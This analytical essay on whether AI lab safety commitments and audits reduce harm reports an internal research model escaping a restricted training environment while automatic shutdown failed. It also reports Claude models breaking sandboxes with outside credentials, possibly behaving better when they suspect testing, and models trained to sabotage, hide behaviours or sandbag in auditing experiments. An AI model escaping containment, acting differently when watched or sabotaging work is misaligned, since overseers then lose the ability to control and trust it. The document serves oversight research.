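OpenAI said it paused some of its training for two weeks that summer because of the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The attack and the evidence came so close together that it is hard to tell which changes came from the framework and which from the attack.

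OpenAI's monitoring rules help to separate the effect of the attack from that of the framework. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. On August 7, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The first rule applies whether or not a model has reached the threshold, so the attack probably explains it, while the second followed from the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the designation in September in *Path to Astra*. The August extension is the best evidence outside Anthropic that a framework can change what a lab does. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

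The new controls were tested on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times, which can be compared with what OpenAI had said in August.

| | What OpenAI described in August | What happened on September 20 |
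|---|---|---|
| Network | No single compromised part should be enough to open a way to the internet | One gap in the filtering appears to have been enough |
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams | Someone acknowledged the alert three minutes later |
| Stopping the run | Staff pause it within 30 minutes unless they can show a false alarm | Automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours |

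The 30-minute rule for pausing applied only to the most serious alerts, but a model reaching the internet from an offline environment seems to qualify. If so, OpenAI noticed the problem faster than its target required but took about two hours longer than its target to stop it. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring system existed and raised alerts would have passed the system.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), it built a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and output also stops if the Control Room breaks down. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that frontier models no longer get internet access during training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards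 after security incident* (2026), citing a November company statement, reports that monitoring now covers all internal use of models with tools.

These measures change the conditions in which models run, unlike most of Marlow's corrective actions. However, the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and in September most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. OpenAI also concedes that a more capable model might still get past the barriers, and it uses its own strongest models to look for gaps.

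No outside auditor had asked for the pause, and no published threshold had required it. An incident led to the safeguard, and the written commitment came only afterwards. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", so the new commitment is still weaker than the technical safeguard.

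### A sharp fall in one test score

Anthropic's models improved sharply on one safety test this year. The company put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with flaws deliberately left in it, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

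This measures almost exactly the behaviour that caused trouble in July, and a twelvefold fall would greatly reduce risk if it carried over to real work. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

In the worst case, the whole improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting that it was being tested. Suppose Mythos 5 never suspected a test, while Mythos 5.2 suspected one in 92% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those. To produce the recorded 3.1% misbehavior rate, Mythos 5.2 would have to misbehave in 39% of the remaining scenarios (8% × 39% ≈ 3.1%), which would make it as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test.

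The other figures make that worst case unlikely. If suspicion of being tested explained most of the fall, Mythos 5.2 should have scored clearly better than Opus 5.5, which voiced less suspicion, but the two are almost level. Mythos 5 also attacked real systems in July while believing it was in a test, so suspicion does not always make a Claude model behave. I think most of the fall is probably real, though unspoken suspicion could still be hiding part of the problem. A fairer comparison would use records of what each model did on ordinary work for staff.

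Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 after months of public embarrassment over what Mythos 5 had done. That embarrassment alone would have been reason enough to train the behaviour out, so even a real fall in it would not be evidence that commitments or audits lower risk.

### The evidence for each link

The chain from a promise to less harm has more evidence at the beginning than at the end.

| Link | Evidence that it has held | Evidence that it has failed |
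|---|---|---|
| From commitment to compliance | Thresholds led Anthropic to protect Opus 4 and OpenAI to monitor Astra more closely | OpenAI took hours to stop a run that it had planned to stop within 30 minutes |
| From compliance to a working safeguard | Anthropic's classifiers blocked most attacks and later versions held out longer | One expert beat the safeguards on Opus 4 in six hours; OpenAI's new network controls had a gap |
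| From a working safeguard to less harm | OpenAI's reconstruction suggests that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the attack on Hugging Face | Spies used Claude for hacking, which the biological safeguards did not cover |
| From an outside check to a working safeguard | Government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them | METR's reviews of Anthropic led to better documents, with no public sign of stronger safeguards |

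There is no direct evidence for the third link in the case of catastrophic misuse. The only direct evidence for it in the case of agents that escape their environments is one reconstruction by the company responsible. No one has traced a single commitment from a promise through an audit to a measured fall in harm.

Better records could fill part of that gap. After the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI may already have the data for a useful study. Until July it monitored some kinds of internal work and not others, so it could count how often agents broke out during each kind and how far they got before anyone stopped them. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI monitored mainly the work it thought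 most dangerous, but it would cover similar models in the same months, with and without monitoring.

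## How far a clean audit should change an estimate of risk

Until someone makes a comparison like that, anyone who relies on a passed audit has to work out roughly how much the pass should lower their estimate of risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires three numbers: the chance of a serious safeguard failure before the audit, the share of such failures the auditor would catch, and how often the auditor would report a failure that isn't there. Nobody has measured all three for a full audit of an AI lab, so the figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

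### What a pass is worth

This example assumes that a lab has a 20% chance of a serious safeguard failure, such as a biology filter that doesn't work. It also assumes that the audit catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm at 10% of the labs that have none. Among 1,000 such labs, 200 would have a failure, and the auditor would catch 120 of these and pass 80. Of the other 800, the auditor would wrongly flag 80 and pass 720.

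chance of a failure after a pass = 80 ÷ (80 + 720) = 10%

A clean audit halves the estimated chance of a failure. A flag would have changed the estimate more, raising it to 60%, because 120 of the 200 flagged labs have a failure.

If the auditor reads only documents and catches 15% of failures, with the same rate of false alarms, a pass changes almost nothing. Secrecy also does damage. Suppose the better audit takes place, but half of all adverse findings, true or false, never become public:

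| Audit | Labs with a failure that seem to pass | Labs without one that seem to pass | Chance of a failure after a public pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, everything published | 80 | 720 | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| Documents only, catches 15% | 170 | 720 | 170 ÷ 890 ≈ 19% |
| Catches 60%, half of adverse findings hidden | 80 + 60 = 140 | 720 + 40 = 760 | 140 ÷ 900 ≈ 16% |

The bottom row assumes that a company hiding a bad result looks the same as one that passed, perhaps because both announce that they have "completed an independent audit". If companies had to announce each audit before it began and publish any pass, silence afterwards would reveal a bad result, and the estimate after a published pass would return to 10%.

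People who start with different estimates of risk can still agree on how much a clean audit should change the odds. In the first example, 40% of labs with a failure pass the audit, compared with 90% of labs without a failure, so a pass multiplies the odds of a failure by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. A pass should therefore lower an estimate of 50% to about 31%, and an estimate of 5% to about 2%.

A high catch rate alone does not make a pass strong evidence of low risk. If an auditor flags 90% of labs with a failure but also 85% of labs without one, a lab that passes still has a 14% chance of a failure. If the auditor instead flags only 10% of labs without a failure, that chance falls below 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about attack tests on models. Labs routinely build models that they know have a dangerous ability and could use these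 models to check their tests, but according to Kaur almost none report how often the tests detect the ability.

A clean audit should also change the estimate less when the harm is rarer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an 80% chance that it does so 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 independent prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 20% to about 2%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run lowers it only to 16%, although a report would show "no harmful answers in 520 attempts" in both cases.

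After a clean audit, the chance of harm can also fall by a smaller proportion than the chance of a failure. Suppose a lab with a failure has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and a lab without one has a 1% chance. If a pass lowers the chance of a failure from 20% to 10%, the chance of an incident falls from 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. This is a fall of about a third rather than a half, because some incidents have other causes.

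A pass also loses value as the lab changes its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If each major change to a model or filter has a 3% chance of introducing a failure, four changes are enough to bring the 10% back to where it started:

1 − 0.9 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 20%

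### Planting faults for auditors to find

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant faults and count how many the auditors find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this on the checks it runs before releasing a model. The company trained three versions of Claude to sabotage its work and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to tell them apart, with help from an automated auditor, and identified all five correctly.

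The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence disappeared when the system averaged over thousands of conversations. An auditor who reads only an AI-written summary could miss what the human found by opening the worst-scoring transcripts.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but an auditor with a true catch rate of 37% would catch all three one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a catch rate below 80% by the same standard would take 14 catches out of 14. Clearing both sound models is even weaker evidence, since an auditor who wrongly accused 78% of sound models would also clear both one time in 20. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is weak evidence that the auditor would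 catch a model that conceals its aims.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used many more models, 56 in all. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An automated auditor had ten guesses at what the behaviour was. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less when they had learned it from examples. An auditor's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of fault. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a sound model.

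*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which human auditors with varying levels of experience flagged 51% of the faulty projects but also 31% of the sound ones. At those rates, a clean audit would lower a 20% chance of a failure only to about 15%.

Finding errors in finished documents is no easier. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to journal reviewers. On average, the reviewers found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors in each paper. The 15% catch rate in the documents-only example is a guess, but even doubling it would leave about a 16% chance of a failure after a pass.

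In all these tests, the auditors knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them try harder. Forensic laboratories have found a way to avoid this problem. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began slipping invented cases into its analysts' ordinary work. Quality staff prepared the blood, drug, gun and fingerprint evidence and recorded the expected results. By 2018 they were aiming for these to make up 5% of each section's monthly cases.

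Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts had completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. The analysts recognised 51 as tests, sometimes because the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer's. One examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar". There were no errors in the 810 cases that remain after excluding those 51 and 40 others in which the analysts knew about the check, which puts the error rate below about 0.4% at 95% confidence.

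The standard for "satisfactory" was fairly generous, though. In one planted drugs case, staff missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint tests, and the case still counted as satisfactory. It exposed a weakness that wasn't visible in the 100% score, and the laboratory added another check. Hundl and colleagues also cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

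An AI lab could copy much of this. Someone outside the audited team, such as a member of the board's safety committee, could switch off the filter on an isolated copy of Marlow's model or add a false record to the access log, then see whether the auditors noticed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes such controlled faults to test whether an organisation detects a problem, contains it and recovers. This need not be expensive. Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies in 2018, nearly all of it on blood samples, although Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

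The main weakness of testing auditors with planted faults is that people can plant only the faults they think of. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. It used ten planted models and a single team of auditors, and warns that this provides no quantitative guarantee. A catch rate for planted faults is best treated as an upper estimate of the catch rate for faults nobody has imagined.

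### Repeat audits and later incidents

Auditors' catch rate can also be estimated without planting faults if a second team repeats their work, as engineers did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. Suppose one team finds 12 problems at a lab and a second team, working separately, finds ten, including six that the first team also found. The first team caught six of the second team's ten, so its catch rate is about 60%, and the lab has about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 problems in all. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

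This works only if the problems one team misses are no harder than average for the other team to find. If both teams ignore models that only staff use, they would agree closely and miss the same failures.

One team's opinion of an AI lab needs checking by a second team, because experienced inspectors often disagree even about restaurant kitchens. In a randomised trial at the health department for Seattle and King County, half of the food inspectors visited restaurants in pairs and scored them separately. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports that they disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions.

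Past clean audits can also be checked against later incidents. If auditors found six failures, and incidents over the next two years exposed four more that had existed during the audits, the auditors caught at most six in ten, because other failures may never have led to an incident that anyone noticed. This method is slow. A check in June 2026 would have missed the January break-in by a Claude model. It also requires auditors to keep their old reports and labs to determine when each failure began.

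### Why six companies are too few

Knowing how often auditors catch failures would still not show whether companies that comply have fewer incidents. The obvious study would score the accord's six companies on compliance, count their incidents and calculate the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. To reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with *n* companies, the correlation, ignoring its sign, has to exceed

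*r* = *t* ÷ √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

where *t* is a cut-off from standard tables. For six companies *t* is 2.776, so *r* is about 0.81. Differences in compliance would have to account for about two-thirds of the variation in incidents (0.81² ≈ 0.66), which is implausible when companies also differ in size, capability and willingness to report. If the true correlation were a respectable 0.5, the study would detect it only about one time in six. Failing to find a correlation would therefore be very weak evidence that compliance doesn't matter.

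Counting incidents in two randomly chosen groups is a better design, but it needs more incidents than the industry is likely to have. Suppose audits halve the number, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this. The difference between the groups must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% power. If the unaudited group expects *N* incidents and incidents are independent:

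0.5*N* = 2.8√(1.5*N*), so *N* ≈ 47

By one approximation, the study needs about 46 expected incidents in the unaudited group and 23 in the audited one. If the unaudited companies had four serious incidents a year, this would take more than 11 years, and even longer if one fault caused several incidents at once.

Assuming a halving is also optimistic. Inspections in American workplaces brought a 9% improvement, and a study would need about 1,850 incidents to detect an improvement that small reliably. The earlier estimate of 940 incidents was lower because a study of that size would detect the improvement only about half the time.

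Tests can provide a large enough sample where incidents cannot. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts in each group, which would produce about 47 harmful answers in one group and 23 in the other. A comparison of incidents would need the same counts, but an automated system could collect the answers quickly. Variations on the same prompt provide less information than unrelated prompts, so a study that used ten versions of each, with a modest correlation between them, would need almost twice as many prompts.

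### Designs that could work

The most practical study would take place inside one company. A lab with 40 product teams could randomly choose 20 to audit in January and audit the rest in July. In June, outsiders would run the same attacks on all 40 products. Every team would still get an audit, so the lab would give up only the choice of order. The Seattle trial set a precedent by randomising among an organisation's own staff.

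The likely problem is spillover. If a team audited in January finds a hole in its filter, it will probably tell the others. The July teams would then improve too, and the audits would appear less effective than they were. Randomizing by groups of teams that share code and managers would limit this. The remaining spillover would make a real benefit harder to detect, so a study that still found one would be more convincing.

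Several companies could also introduce audits in stages, in a random order. If three of six companies began at once and the other three never did, there would be only 20 ways to choose the first three. Even if every audited company did better than every unaudited one, there would be a one in 20 chance of getting that result by luck. If all six began at different times, there would be 720 possible orders, and researchers could compare each company with its own past and with companies not yet audited. With only six companies, the study could still detect only a large effect unless each company supplied frequent measurements, such as monthly attack tests.

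The White House accord missed a chance to do this by giving all six companies the same deadline for hiring an auditor. The companies could still stagger the next step, such as unannounced checks. It would be hard to defend withholding a safeguard from a company known to need it, but there are too few auditors to start everywhere at once, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide which companies go first.

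Any of these studies should register its outcome in advance. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish the harm categories, the size of change they want to detect, how they will choose their prompts and which results will lead to which decisions. But AI systems change so fast that a measure chosen in January may make little sense by December. If Marlow registers "attacks on filter version 4" and replaces the filter in May, it will have nothing left to measure. It could instead register the hazard and the procedure, such as a 100-hour attack on whatever version customers have that month. An outside referee could approve changes before anyone sees the results.

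### Sharing near misses

Events that could have caused serious harm but didn't are much more common than disasters. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. That would exceed the 69 incidents a study would need to detect a halving of the incident rate, although the cases may have little in common.

The aviation industry began collecting reports of such events after a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

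NASA has run a reporting system for the whole aviation industry since 1976. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the system is independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Analysts remove identifying details, put the most useful reports in a public database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. They have received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because pilots would not trust a body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA also has a policy of waiving sanctions for people who report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

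AI companies would object that a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or teach an attacker how to break a safeguard. In aviation, a neutral body receives the details and publishes only the lesson. A similar body for AI could report that "an agent reached the internet through a shared server that nobody was monitoring" without naming the company or its model, and other labs could then check their own servers. With so few labs, outsiders might still guess which one it was, so the body might have to hold some reports until it could combine them with others.

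California's SB 53 is a poor substitute so far. It did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The incident reports it does require are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only anonymised totals once a year (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). Annual totals would not have warned another lab about an unmonitored server. The state also both receives the reports and sues companies, and *Beyond Training* (2026) warns against combining these roles. Drawing on aviation, it recommends separating companies, regulators and investigators, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

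In a trial of audits, researchers should count near misses, such as each attempt by an agent to reach a blocked address, from automatic logs that work the same way in every team. Voluntary reports would be a bad measure of risk because an audit might encourage staff to report more, which would make the audited teams look more dangerous. NASA calls the number of accidents its voluntary reporting system has prevented "unknowable". Researchers could still use voluntary reports to find the kinds of event that the logs were missing.
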